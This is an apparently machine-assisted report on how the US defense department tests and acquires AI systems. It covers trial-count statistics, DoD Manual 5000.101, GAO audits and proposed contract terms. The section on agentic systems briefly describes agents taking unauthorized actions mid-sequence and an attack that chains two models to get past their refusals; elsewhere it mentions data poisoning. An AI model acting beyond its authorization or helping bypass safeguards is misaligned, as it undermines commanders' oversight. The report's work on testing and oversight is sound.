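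The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), another chapter of the study, explains that most current models don't learn in the field and respond to a given input in a fixed way. The detector's results vary because the pictures vary, with dust, sensor noise and odd angles. All sensors face these conditions, but trained models often fail in strange ways. Testers therefore treat each picture as a draw from a large population and estimate how often the detector is right.

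### How many trials are enough

Suppose the requirement is that the detector find 99 percent of trucks in clear daylight, and the plan allows no misses. If the true detection rate is R, the chance of finding n trucks in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. Testers want a detector that falls short of 99 percent to have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing, which is what "95 percent confidence" means here. They need the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is 0.05 or less. In general, for a reliability R and a confidence C, the number of trials is

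n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With these figures it is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the test takes 299 trucks.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Trials at 80% confidence | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth multiplies the trials by about ten. Lowering the confidence saves much less.

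The developer also needs to build a detector far better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. A detector that finds exactly 99 percent of trucks has only a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a miss, while one that finds 99.9 percent has about a 74 percent chance. The plan could allow one miss, but the test would then need 473 trials to give the same confidence.

Testing a motor 299 times might take a day or two. Testing a missile that many times would cost more than most programs could pay, so testers accept lower confidence and rely on physics and component tests. A computer can run a detector on 299 pictures in seconds, but someone has to drive real trucks past a real camera to get those pictures.

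Retraining multiplies the number of trials needed. If the developers release ten versions a year and no evidence carries over from one version to the next, the program needs 2,990 trials a year. That rises to 11,960 if the requirement applies separately to clear days, clear nights, foggy days and foggy nights.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, the detection rate is the same in each, the test conditions match those of the mission, and testers know the correct answer for every trial. Independence is the easiest assumption to get wrong. If testers drive a truck past the camera 13 times and save 23 video frames from each pass, they have 299 frames, but those within a pass are nearly identical, so the detector will tend to get all 23 right or all 23 wrong. In the worst case, the 299 frames amount to only 13 independent trials, and a perfect score demonstrates a reliability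 of only 79 percent at 95 percent confidence.

The figure of 2,990, however, is too pessimistic, because it leaves out what testers learned from earlier versions. If the developers retrain the detector with some added tractor pictures, it will probably keep most of its skill with trucks. Testers can account for this crudely by counting each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is a half, 299 old successes count as about 150, and the next version needs only 150 new trials. Ten versions would then take 299 + 9 × 150, or 1,649 trials. But testers have to choose the fraction by judgment, because the mathematics doesn't determine whether it should be a half or a tenth.

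Comparing the versions directly is better. Testers keep a store of recorded pictures and run the old and new detectors on all of them. If the two give the same answer on 2,995 randomly chosen pictures, testers can be 95 percent confident, by the formula above, that the versions disagree less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the old version was at least 99 percent reliable, the new one is at least 98.9 percent reliable. The combined confidence is closer to 90 percent, because the findings about the old version's reliability and the disagreement rate could each be wrong. In practice the versions will disagree on some pictures, because the developers retrained the model to change something, but people have to check only those pictures. Recordings can't show how crews react to the new boxes, so testers still need a small live trial.

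Drawing on Project Maven, the National Academies committee expected the amount of testing for each new version to depend on how much the update changed, with most later versions needing less. For systems critical to safety or to the mission, it agreed with DOT&E that every substantive update needs an operational test before fielding, but thought a short test could be enough, perhaps in a realistic simulation.

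### A good score on the wrong mix

Suppose the detector is right 96 percent of the time in desert and 70 percent of the time in snow. Testers work mostly at a desert range, so 90 percent of their pictures show desert and 10 percent show snow. The overall score is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70, or 93.4 percent. If the vehicle then goes somewhere with 40 percent desert and 60 percent snow, the score drops to 0.4 × 96 + 0.6 × 70, or 80.4 percent. If the requirement was 90 percent, the detector met it in testing but does not meet it in the field.

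Testers who recorded the results by terrain can calculate the mission score before the vehicle leaves, but their estimate may be imprecise. Only 50 of the 500 test pictures show snow. If the detector gets 35 of them right, its true rate in snow could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 81 percent, and the mission score could be anywhere from the low 70s to the high 80s. If the testers had instead taken 250 of the 500 pictures in each terrain and weighted the results afterward, they could have estimated the mission score to within about 3.5 points either way. A test plan should therefore oversample difficult conditions, even if they are rare at the test range or in the expected mission.

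This correction also rests on assumptions. It treats "snow" as one condition with one error rate, though fresh snow at noon and dirty snow at dusk may give quite different results. It requires a forecast of the mission mix, which a commander may not have a year ahead. And it can't account for forest if nobody took pictures there.

A detector's test results depend on the mix of objects as well as the terrain. Suppose the detector boxes 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly boxes 4 percent of everything else. In a test with 500 trucks and 500 other vehicles, it draws 450 correct boxes and 20 false ones, so 96 percent of its boxes are right. On a civilian road, where perhaps 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military trucks, it draws 18 correct boxes and 39 false ones, so only 32 percent are right. Yet its accuracy, the share of all vehicles it classifies correctly, rises from 93 to 96 percent, because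 most vehicles are civilian and it rarely boxes those. A program manager who reported only accuracy could truthfully say that performance had improved, even if the crew had learned to ignore the boxes because most were wrong.

### What the official documents require

At the time of the committee's study, DOT&E had not published department-wide guidance on testing AI. One of its officials told the committee that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for AI and that the office did not yet have equivalents.

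The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) introduced formal rules for operational and live-fire testing on every acquisition pathway. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and addresses the problems above in some detail.

The manual separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers so that both sides can measure the model in the same way. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from the developers. It must share no pictures with the other three, represent real operations, and include conditions unlike those in training. For the detector, the snow pictures belong in this set. Even if the shared set were mostly desert pictures, a good independent set would let the program discover the 70 percent figure before fielding the detector.

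Withholding the fourth set matters more when a program retrains often. If the developers learn which stored pictures the detector missed, they will fix those misses, and after ten rounds a high score may show only that they have tuned the detector to the test. According to the manual, the independent set should also grow over time, which helps if some of the old pictures leak.

The test plan must specify when and how often the model is retrained and what further testing follows. Testers have to allow for the possibility that training twice on the same data will produce different models. The program manager must write down what will trigger new operational testing after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system. Testers are to make it possible to detect data drift early and to support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

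The manual also requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of boxes that are right) and recall (the share of trucks found). These would expose the problem on the civilian road if the test data had the right mix. Beyond the model itself, testers must examine whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it is operating outside the conditions it was built for. Live-fire testing must include attacks on the model, such as poisoned data and inputs designed to fool it.

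The manual gives no sample sizes. It requires the test organization to define what counts as adequate and to identify the retesting each new model needs. A single number could hardly suit everything the manual covers, from cameras to drones, but two programs with identical detectors could both claim to comply even if one ran 299 trials per version and the other ran 30. DOT&E reviews the plans for programs on its oversight list and could object to 30 trials, but the secretary of defense ordered cuts to its staff in May 2025.

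The department has advice on developmental testing but no rule. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components" because small changes in the input can change the output and models have too many parameters to explore (a vision model may have hundreds of millions). Configurations also change so fast that testers struggle to generalize from one test to the next. The guidebook limits this warning to machine learning and treats older AI, in which people wrote the rules, as "just software" for testing purposes.

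The guidebook recommends involving testers early, while the model is still being developed, and having them check whether each requirement is testable in practice as well as in principle. "Find 99.9 percent of trucks in every weather" is testable in principle, but it would take 2,995 trials for each kind of weather. The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behavior. A proof might show that no brightness change below a certain size can remove the detection box from a given picture. It would not show that the box was correct, so proofs can supplement trials but not replace them.

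CDAO issued its own frameworks for testers, covering systems integration, operational testing, and how people and systems work together. The systems integration framework came out in April 2024. The frameworks grew out of Project Maven's procedures, which CDAO's predecessor refined. The National Academies committee advised the Air Force to use CDAO's material until DOT&E published its own.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that the department's policies are mandatory, while its guidance is generally optional. The manual uses "must" and implements DoD Instruction 5000.98, which GAO still treated as the current policy on operational testing in December 2025. The guidebook and the frameworks are advice that program offices may ignore. A month before GAO published its report, the secretary ordered the department to streamline its test requirements and reduce test oversight, and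 that order is broad enough to affect the manual.

### Systems that act in many steps

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model, like the detector, learns from labeled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department intended to add these subjects once test procedures had matured. The manual does, however, list hallucinations, a typical fault of generative AI, among the things a test plan should allow for.

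Procurement has moved faster than the manual. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own tools and sources and often keeping a memory of what it has done. The department promised "rigorous testing", but the manual doesn't cover these agents if they run on language models, as most current agents do.

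In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how much confidence existing test methods can provide in agentic systems that help commanders direct forces. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified the assumptions behind each practice, eight in total. They argued that all eight are less reliable for agentic systems.

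| What test methods assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Behavior falls into classes that testers can sample | Reassigning a repair unit and reassigning the unit that screens the main attack look like the same kind of action |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sensors and databases to consult |
| Connections to other systems are fixed before fielding | A coalition partner's agent joins later, with its own rules |
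| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | An early variation changes every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and its output doesn't reveal whether it followed new intelligence or misread the commander |
| Tested parts predict the behavior of the whole | A supply plan and a strike plan are each sound but assume different timetables |
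| A human operator can act as a control | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can review them |

The figure of 299 depends on the fourth assumption. With the detector, testers can come close to satisfying it by spacing out their trials. With an agent, they are testing a whole sequence of actions. If each of 20 steps goes right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, the whole sequence goes right only about 82 percent of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a wrong conclusion at step 3 becomes an input at step 4. The final answer may also look fine even if the agent took an unauthorized action along the way.

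On the seventh assumption, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3 percent of the time. An attacker who used them together succeeded 43 percent of the time. The experiment didn't involve a command system, but it shows that testing components separately can badly underestimate the risk of using them together.

They conclude that published methods do not adequately support a broad claim such as "the agent is safe," but that narrower claims might be supportable, and they list ten. A program could limit the agent to one role in stated conditions, evaluate its whole sequence of actions instead of only the final answer, and have separate software check high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect. After fielding, staff could keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, feed it a sample of the live inputs,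 and see how far the fielded agent has drifted from it. Test evidence would have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge that most of this is reasoned from how agents work, not from tests of a military system. Many of the proposed methods are new and untried in command and control, and classified programs may already have solved some of the problems. They also left the eighth assumption, on human supervision, largely unassessed, although the department relies on it heavily in its public promises. But several of the points hardly need an experiment. For example, an agent that accumulates memory will differ by its third week of service from the system that testers approved, and the change will go unreviewed if only a new version number triggers another approval.

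### A test culture worth keeping

Air Force leaders asked a National Academies committee how to test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. The committee soon decided it couldn't answer without also examining how the service buys them. It found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing or acquiring AI and mostly improvised from project to project.

Maven was the National Academies committee's best example. The Maven team searched for existing formal requirements that a commercial vision model could help meet, then set measurable targets for each model. It checked the data, tested each model alone, tested it again in an integration lab, and finally tried it in flight. The models had no formal performance requirement, so the team and the users agreed on whether each one did well enough compared with working without AI. One contractor's evaluation system, which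 ran models against withheld data, cut evaluation time from months to hours. The committee conceded that such a loose approach could produce vague specifications. Constant discussion between developers, testers and users was meant to prevent this.

Its main organizational proposal was an AI testing "champion", a general or senior civilian reporting to the secretary of the Air Force. The service had already named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but the committee found that no single person below the secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes. As a precedent, it cited a group that the Air Force chief of staff had chartered to lead work on experimentation under a single general, before an earlier study on the subject had finished. That group was still active years later, but one success is weak evidence that the approach works in general. A champion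 could move money and settle disputes between test centers, but couldn't supply the missing test designs.

The committee also wanted a new culture for AI testing, one more tolerant of risk and more willing to adapt, but it considered much of the old culture an asset. The National Academies attribute the Air Force's safety and capability to 75 years of disciplined testing, with many trained testers, dedicated organizations, steady funding and career-long education. One test wing alone flies more than 1,900 test missions a year. The committee warned that leaders who rushed to change this culture without understanding it could do irreversible harm.

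Much of what testing AI requires resembles existing Air Force practice. Withholding data from developers extends the long-standing separation between operational testers and the people who build a system. Air Force testers are experienced in judging how pilots and machines work together, which is similar to judging whether a crew trusts an AI system too much. The service has also trained for decades against pilots who play the enemy, and the committee wanted red teams to attack AI models in a similar way. Testers who already expect to argue about the number of trials and the realism of the conditions know that a good demonstration isn't enough.

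The National Academies say that the old separation of developmental from operational testing fails for AI. Speakers gave the committee two examples of problems that arise when a model has to follow the schedule of its host system. In one, a delay in an aircraft's flight tests held up the testing of an AI component that was otherwise ready for rapid trials. In the other, the owner of a hardware program placed overly restrictive conditions on updates to the model it carried. The committee proposed doing much of the AI testing before the model is integrated into the full weapon, which would change the order of the tests but keep them independent and realistic.

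### Why testers arrive late

Both the manual and the guidebook depend on involving testers early. In an audit of weapons testing in general, GAO examined whether the department's policies provide for that. It compared the policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (virtual copies of a product) and the linked records behind them, and collecting user feedback throughout.

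GAO found some of this in the policies for software and urgent needs. The policies for major capabilities and the middle tier, where most of the weapons money goes, largely lacked it. Officials from nearly half of the eight programs GAO looked at said they hadn't asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy, the document that sets out how a program will buy and develop its system.

A late start is a problem for AI because testers need the contractor's data. Manual 5000.101 makes the program manager responsible for giving them access to training data and model specifications. But the contractor will provide these only if the contract requires it or the department pays for them. Air Force testers told GAO that in some cases getting data and models had taken an extra year of negotiation. In a year, a detector updated every five weeks would go through about ten versions.

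The officials GAO interviewed gave different reasons for such problems. Air Force Test Center officials said that testers had historically not shared their findings with a program until the final report was signed, so known faults went unfixed in the meantime. They called for a cultural shift, and the practice does look like habit, since GAO mentions no rule behind it. Navy testers said that program managers have little incentive to approach them early, because many prefer to delay testing while they work on other problems. Air Force and Navy officials also said that testers depend on programs to pay for new digital tools, which some programs can't afford.

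The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the department independent advice, had reported on the same subject in August 2024. According to GAO, the board recommended that programs test continuously during development and reuse test work done before their formal start instead of repeating it. It also recommended designing new systems so that testers could automate as much of their work as possible, which is the only practical way to run thousands of trials on every new version of a model. A DOT&E official told GAO that the test community already knew about these issues and that DOT&E was acting on them through its own plan.

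GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was for the Navy to add agreements on continuing user feedback to its test policy. The department accepted that testers should have a say in acquisition strategies, but replied that test policy had no authority to require this until the acquisition office changed its own policy, which that office agreed to do. GAO asked the Navy to make a similar change, but the Navy preferred to wait for the department's new acquisition policy. The obstacle here is the division of authority between offices, which would delay even testers who already use modern methods.

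## How AI risk policy reaches program plans and contracts

The Air Force testers spent an extra year negotiating for data and models because of choices that program offices had made long before. A contracting officer is unlikely to require training data unless the program's plans mention it.

For the principle that AI should be traceable to affect the vehicle detector, policy writers must first turn it into a required section of a planning document. The program office must then fill in that section, a contracting officer must turn the entry into a contract clause, and the contractor must deliver a record of which images trained which version of the model. If anyone skips a step, nobody can look up which images were used, even though traceability is still official policy.

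### Tracing policy through an invented program

Lugo and Davis examined how far written policy reaches into program plans and contracts. Both are at Purdue University; one is an acquisition professional and the other a software engineering researcher. They listed 20 documents, some mandatory and some advisory, that were current in November 2025 and that a program office on the Software Acquisition Pathway may need. These include the pathway's 2020 instruction, ten instructions on subjects such as engineering, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and three sets of service rules. They also include four department documents on Responsible AI and AI testing, and a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on buying AI.

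They then invented a program, Targeting AI, that combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It runs on computers near the fighting, often with a poor connection, which makes it harder to update the model and check the result. For comparison, they invented a conventional flight planner that calculates fuel-efficient routes from aircraft, weather and airspace data. Both programs must produce the same planning documents, so a gap that affects both is a general weakness of the pathway, while a gap that affects only Targeting AI probably has something to do with AI.

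Lugo and Davis assessed five concerns for each program. They rated the guidance "explicit" if it included a direct order, an assigned role, a trigger for a decision or a specific content requirement. "Partial" meant that a relevant document existed but lacked the detail an office would need to manage the risk consistently. "Absent" meant that the office would have to work it out alone. These are the ratings for Targeting AI:

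| Concern | Rating | Main planning documents | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance and data rights | Partial | Program protection plan, intellectual property strategy, data strategy | Missing content |
| Testing | Explicit | Test strategy | None, but the AI advice is in separate documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Cybersecurity strategy, program protection plan | Missing content |
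| Lifecycle management | Partial | Product support strategy | Missing trigger or decision point |
| Human oversight | Partial | Acquisition strategy, human-systems plans | Missing trigger or decision point |

They found the guidance generally adequate for the flight planner on all five. The comparison may make conventional software look slightly better than it should, because they gave the flight planner data that already had owners and regular updates. A conventional program with badly kept data might run into some of the same gaps.

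### The gaps and their likely consequences

The protection plan covers theft and compromise of data, but not whether the labels are correct. The intellectual property instruction clearly directs programs to plan early for the rights they will need. The data guidance assigns owners and lists general qualities that data should have. But a program office can follow all of this without recording where the training data came from, how accurate the labels must be, how to number versions of the data set, or what the contractor must deliver for retraining.

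Suppose the detector's contractor labels 60,000 images at a minute each, which takes 1,000 hours. The program office gets the images and the right to use them but doesn't ask for the labels or the labeling instructions. Two years later, the vehicle moves to a snowy region and another company wins the retraining work. That company has to repeat the 1,000 hours of labeling, and it may label half-hidden trucks differently. Lugo and Davis warn that a program could secure enough rights to field its first version and still find retraining infeasible.

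The guidance is strong on cybersecurity. The program manager is accountable for it and must assess suppliers and development tools throughout the system's life. The guidance is weak on traceability because no one has to keep a record linking each release to its data, training settings, model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), outside software and configuration. Ordinary version control is enough for the flight planner because it contains no trained model.

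Suppose version 7 of the detector misses trucks that version 6 found. The cause could be a bug in the code that shrinks the picture, a batch of bad labels, images that an adversary planted, or a flaw in a pretrained model that the contractor downloaded. Without a release record that lets them list everything that changed between the two versions, engineers may be unable to tell an attack from an accident or to restore version 6 exactly.

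For lifecycle management, the product support strategy covers updates and long-term maintenance. Lugo and Davis found no standard method for detecting drift, the decline in performance that distribution shift causes. They also found no rule for how much decline should lead to retraining or a new approval. A program office might then treat a new model as a routine software update and skip the checks the model needs.

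A trigger can be a single sentence, such as "Each month, staff shall check the detector against 100 trucks from field recordings and shall review the model if it finds fewer than 85." If the true detection rate is still 90 percent and detections are independent, this check gives a false alarm about 4 percent of the time, or roughly once every two years. If the rate has fallen to 80 percent, each check has about an 87 percent chance of catching the drop. Someone has to collect the recordings every month and establish how many trucks they contain. That work needs a budget, so the trigger belongs in the early plans.

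This gap may be smaller than Lugo and Davis suggest, because their list leaves out Manual 5000.101, which had taken effect 11 months earlier. The manual's rules on retesting triggers and monitoring plans cover some of what they found missing. But the rules set no numerical threshold, so "partial" could still be the right rating.

Several policies support human oversight, including the ethical principles, the 2021 memorandum and the 2022 Responsible AI plan. But the pathway does not require an oversight plan, or a review before development begins to confirm that operators will be able to override the system. A mission planner can check a proposed flight route against known fuel, weight and weather, but the operator of Targeting AI has to judge uncertain recommendations and notice when the system is outside the conditions it was built for. Lugo and Davis see a risk that the department will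 deploy such a system without documented limits on its use or a technical means of overriding it.

The ratings for testing and oversight also show how much the coding depended on judgment. The AI-specific material for both is in supplementary documents. Lugo and Davis rated testing explicit because programs must write a test strategy and can apply CDAO's testing advice to it, and they rated oversight partial because it has no document of its own. The distinction is reasonable, but another coder might have rated testing partial too, since CDAO's advice is optional. Lugo and Davis expect that offices unaware of the advice may fall back on narrow tests designed for conventional software. The manual they left out is mandatory, which strengthens the case for the explicit rating.

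### A sub-path for AI

The Software Acquisition Pathway has two sub-paths, one for applications and one for software embedded in equipment. Lugo and Davis propose adding a third for AI-enabled programs. Each program's data strategy would include an "AI Data Annex" covering training and evaluation data, and its product support strategy would have to define triggers for monitoring, retraining, returning to an earlier version and seeking a new approval. The record linking data versions to model weights and the Responsible AI provisions on oversight would become mandatory. Lugo and Davis also want an organization such as CDAO or the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, to collect lessons from programs at set review points.

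A program office can already do most of this, but Lugo and Davis argue that it must know what to ask for, and that an office without the expertise will probably accept whatever approach the contractor prefers. The problem is therefore partly a shortage of experts, for whom better rules could substitute.

An office could fill the annex with boilerplate, as it could with an assurance case, but a reviewer can spot an empty section more easily than a subject no one was required to cover. The department would also have to decide where the sub-path begins, since the vehicle detector is both embedded software and AI.

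Lugo and Davis acknowledge the study's limits. The author with acquisition experience assigned all the ratings alone, so the study doesn't measure whether a second person would agree. Both programs are invented, and the analysis stops at the end of the planning phase. The study is good evidence that the written guidance has gaps in particular places, but it can't show how often those gaps harm real programs, because a capable office may fill them on its own.

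### Terms for data, testing and updates

Gaps in a plan are much harder to fix after the government signs a contract, because the vendor can then charge for whatever is missing or refuse to supply it. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the memorandum on Lugo and Davis's list, sets out terms for federal AI contracts. Applied to the detector, the main ones would work like this:

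- Data and models: the contract states who owns what. It also permanently bars the contractor from training commercial models on the Army's nonpublic road footage without explicit consent.
- Access for testers: the contractor provides the access and time that the government needs for an independent evaluation. The government tests on its own withheld pictures, much as Manual 5000.101 requires.
- Updates: OMB encourages agencies to make a vendor meet performance standards before it deploys a new version, and to require a return to the old version if the new one falls short.
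- Dependence on one vendor: the contract includes protections against "lock-in", where changing vendors becomes too expensive. These might be data and models in a portable form, help in training a successor, or rights to the code and models that the vendor produces under the contract.

Lugo and Davis relied on this memorandum in their lifecycle rating. They gave a partial rating overall but judged that the memorandum's terms made monitoring and control of updates explicit for Targeting AI. However, OMB exempts AI that an agency acquires as a component of a national security system. Under federal law, these systems include equipment integral to a weapon and systems for commanding military forces. A targeting system would almost certainly be exempt, and the scout vehicle's detector probably would be too. The program office could still copy the terms, but it couldn't tell a reluctant vendor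 that the memorandum requires them. The lifecycle rating therefore looks too generous based on the documents that Lugo and Davis used, though the manual they left out would restore some support for it.

OMB left AI in national security systems to guidance from the Department of Defense, according to a legal analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2025). The contract terms for those systems therefore depend on whether the department has written its own guidance.

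### Guidance that the services are waiting for

A 2023 GAO review found that neither the department nor any military service had formal guidance on acquiring AI. Officials had been adapting the Software Acquisition Pathway for AI but had issued nothing by December 2022. One of them said the department had paused work on department-wide guidance when it set up CDAO, to wait until the new office had a clear plan. An Army official said that, without guidance, Army commands could approach procurement as they saw fit.

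To see what guidance might contain, GAO gathered information from 13 companies in fields such as defense, banking and health care, and identified 31 factors that the companies consider when acquiring AI. It grouped these into mission need, the business case, contracting, testing, and planning for the future. Many of the contracting factors concern what happens when a vendor fails or a better one comes along. Four companies use terms such as escrow clauses, which give the buyer access to the model's source code if the vendor goes bankrupt. One company makes sure that at least one other vendor could supply any AI product it buys and is wary of products that run on only one company's cloud.

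Other advice from the companies addresses the gaps that Lugo and Davis later found. The companies said buyers should consider the cost of retraining when they plan their tests, and those who will maintain the model should arrange to receive the training and evaluation infrastructure along with the data. Two companies don't always share their performance metrics with vendors during a trial, for much the same reason that military testers withhold test data. GAO chose companies with AI expertise, and its sample doesn't represent industry as a whole. The companies were also describing their own habits, so the list is a sensible source of questions for buyers to ask, but it doesn't prove that the practices work.

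Some defense offices had already written informal aids. Vendors often asked the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, how to align their proposals with the 2020 ethical principles, so it produced worksheets that take developers through the principles question by question. The Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a guidebook on acquiring AI. These aids turn principles into tasks, but program offices are not required to use them.

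GAO recommended that CDAO lead the writing of department-wide guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then each write their own. The department agreed to all four recommendations. In August 2026, GAO listed the first as partially addressed and the other three as open. In its latest progress note, from May 2025, GAO described a draft decision aid in internal review and plans for information on access to training data. The department may have done more since then. The Navy expected to update its guidance within 90 days of a new CDAO strategy, and the Air Force expected to finish by January 2026.

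GAO had worded the service recommendations to begin "after DOD issues" its guidance, so one delay held up all four. But GAO mentions no rule that prevented a service from starting earlier. Several Navy commands had begun drafting policy by February 2025, and the Air Force guidebook suggests that at least one service had people who could do the work. The services seem more likely to have waited for headquarters out of habit, or to avoid writing everything twice, than because of a legal constraint.

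### Four defense purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, including 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025. Four of the acquisitions were in defense: Maven; the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared infrastructure for developing AI; Cyclops, a targeting aid for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle; and NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot. GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety and relied heavily on what officials said, so the cases illustrate problems but don't show how common they are.

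Maven had impressed the National Academies committee with its loose early requirements and constant discussion between developers and users. But the officials who now run it at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the department had funded Maven without well-defined requirements in order to move quickly. Because the contracts lacked those requirements, officials couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. Discussion may be enough to build a good model with a willing vendor, but it gives the government little to enforce when a vendor falls short. Officials have since been adding metrics and model performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

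The Maven team also had trouble deciding how much intellectual property and data to buy. It held a two-day meeting of legal, program and contracting staff, and officials still wanted more training afterward. The team's later contracts have more specific terms on data ownership. The team also gave several vendors fairly small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments, which reduces dependence on any one vendor.

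The Army's experience with the XM-30 shows what such dependence might cost. Officials received proposals to license the targeting AI for around $300,000 per vehicle per year. That would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army refused and is looking for cheaper arrangements. It could refuse because it had not yet committed to the product. It would have been in a weaker position if it had already built its vehicles around one vendor's model.

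Project Linchpin officials told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model and overlook the infrastructure that supports it afterward. They also said the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by operations and maintenance doesn't fit AI. Both points help explain why a program might have no money for monitoring, even if its manager wants it.

The type of agreement also affects which protections the government gets. In July 2025 the department gave four leading AI companies agreements worth up to $200 million each under "other transaction" authority, which is largely exempt from federal acquisition regulations. The exemption can attract companies that dislike government contracting, and it leaves room to negotiate unusual rights. But the usual protections don't always come by default, so officials have to choose which ones to include. An office that doesn't know to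 ask for tester access could easily end up without it.

Civilian cases show how omissions from a contract can limit an agency later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency couldn't share a damage-assessment model's results with its federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained certain data rights at the start. On another project, the agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then couldn't require the vendor to test the AI after the award.

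None of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to record what they learned from buying AI, and officials said this was why they didn't do so systematically. As with the services' guidance, GAO reports no rule against recording these lessons. The likelier obstacle is that the work mostly benefits the next buyer rather than the office that does it. GAO recommended that the Defense Department require officials to collect lessons, including useful contract clauses, and share them with other agencies. The department agreed, and GAO listed the recommendation as open in July 2026.

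The 2022 Responsible AI plan assigned CDAO and two other offices to develop an acquisition toolkit with sample contract language on testing, performance monitoring and data rights. The toolkit was meant to carry the principles into contracts. It was supposed to be ready by now, but GAO reported that it was still under development in September 2025, more than three years after the plan.

### A framework for program managers

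*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) proposes a more forceful remedy, a framework of nine recommendations that begins with a binding department-wide instruction on acquiring AI. Under the framework, contractors would have to deliver a data card, which describes a data set's origin, labels and known gaps, and a model card, which describes a model's design, performance and weaknesses. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, wrote the paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, partly in response to the secretary's January 2026 order that vendors be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release.

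These cards would be part of an "AI bill of materials" that accompanies each model. The other five parts are the model's training history, a list of pretrained components and their licenses, a list of other software, red-team results, and a statement of the government's rights to each component. With this bill of materials, the engineers investigating version 7 of the detector could see what had changed. The program office might also discover that the contractor had built on a free model whose license prohibits government use.

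The data card and training history would fill much the same gaps as Lugo and Davis's data annex and release record. Lugo and Davis mainly want to change what a program office writes in its plans, while Courtney also wants to specify what the contractor hands over. The contractor can put a price on a deliverable, which is also probably easier to enforce than a plan because the program office can refuse to accept an incomplete one.

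Courtney also proposes a "Joint Deployment Rights" clause. Commercial licenses can limit a product to one program or group of users, and older contracts may refer only to one service's program. If the Army bought the detector on such terms, the Marine Corps might need a legal review before using it. Under the new clause, any part of the department could use, modify, test and redeploy the model. Courtney accepts that this would deter some vendors. The department would also need to renegotiate existing contracts, starting with those that matter most to its priority projects.

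Courtney suggests three tiers of approval. Low-risk tools such as chatbots would go through an automated check in 72 hours. Once one service had certified a mission-support tool, such as an intelligence aid, the next service would give it a 15-day review. Targeting and other safety-critical systems would need a full assurance case. The detector could fall into either of the last two tiers, depending on whether officials see it as an aid to analysis or as part of targeting. The dispute over its software control category is much the same.

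After fielding, programs would run automated checks for drift and update their assurance cases every year. Courtney doesn't specify how much drift should trigger retraining, so each office would have to choose its own threshold.

No program has tried Courtney's proposed framework, and Courtney offers no evidence that reviewers could meet its 72-hour and 15-day limits. Courtney also names the lack of cost estimates as a limitation and expects the services to resist giving up control over certification. Courtney's estimate that the department could issue the binding instruction within 90 days seems optimistic, because the department agreed to write AI acquisition guidance in 2023 and was still reviewing a draft decision aid almost two years later.

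## What congressional researchers and auditors have found about offices, staff and culture

CDAO's slow progress on acquisition guidance could come from a cautious culture, a shortage of people to write it, or doubt about who may issue it. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), GAO and the department's inspector general have all published evidence on this. CRS summarizes existing studies and conversations with experts for members of Congress. It doesn't audit, so a statement in a CRS report is usually only as reliable as the article or conversation behind it. In their audits, GAO and the inspector general examine documents, interview officials, make recommendations and check later whether anyone acted on them.

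### How CRS describes the obstacles

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (version of November 10, 2020) groups the obstacles to military AI under technology, process, personnel and culture. This version predates CDAO and covers AI adoption in general, with risk management as a small part.

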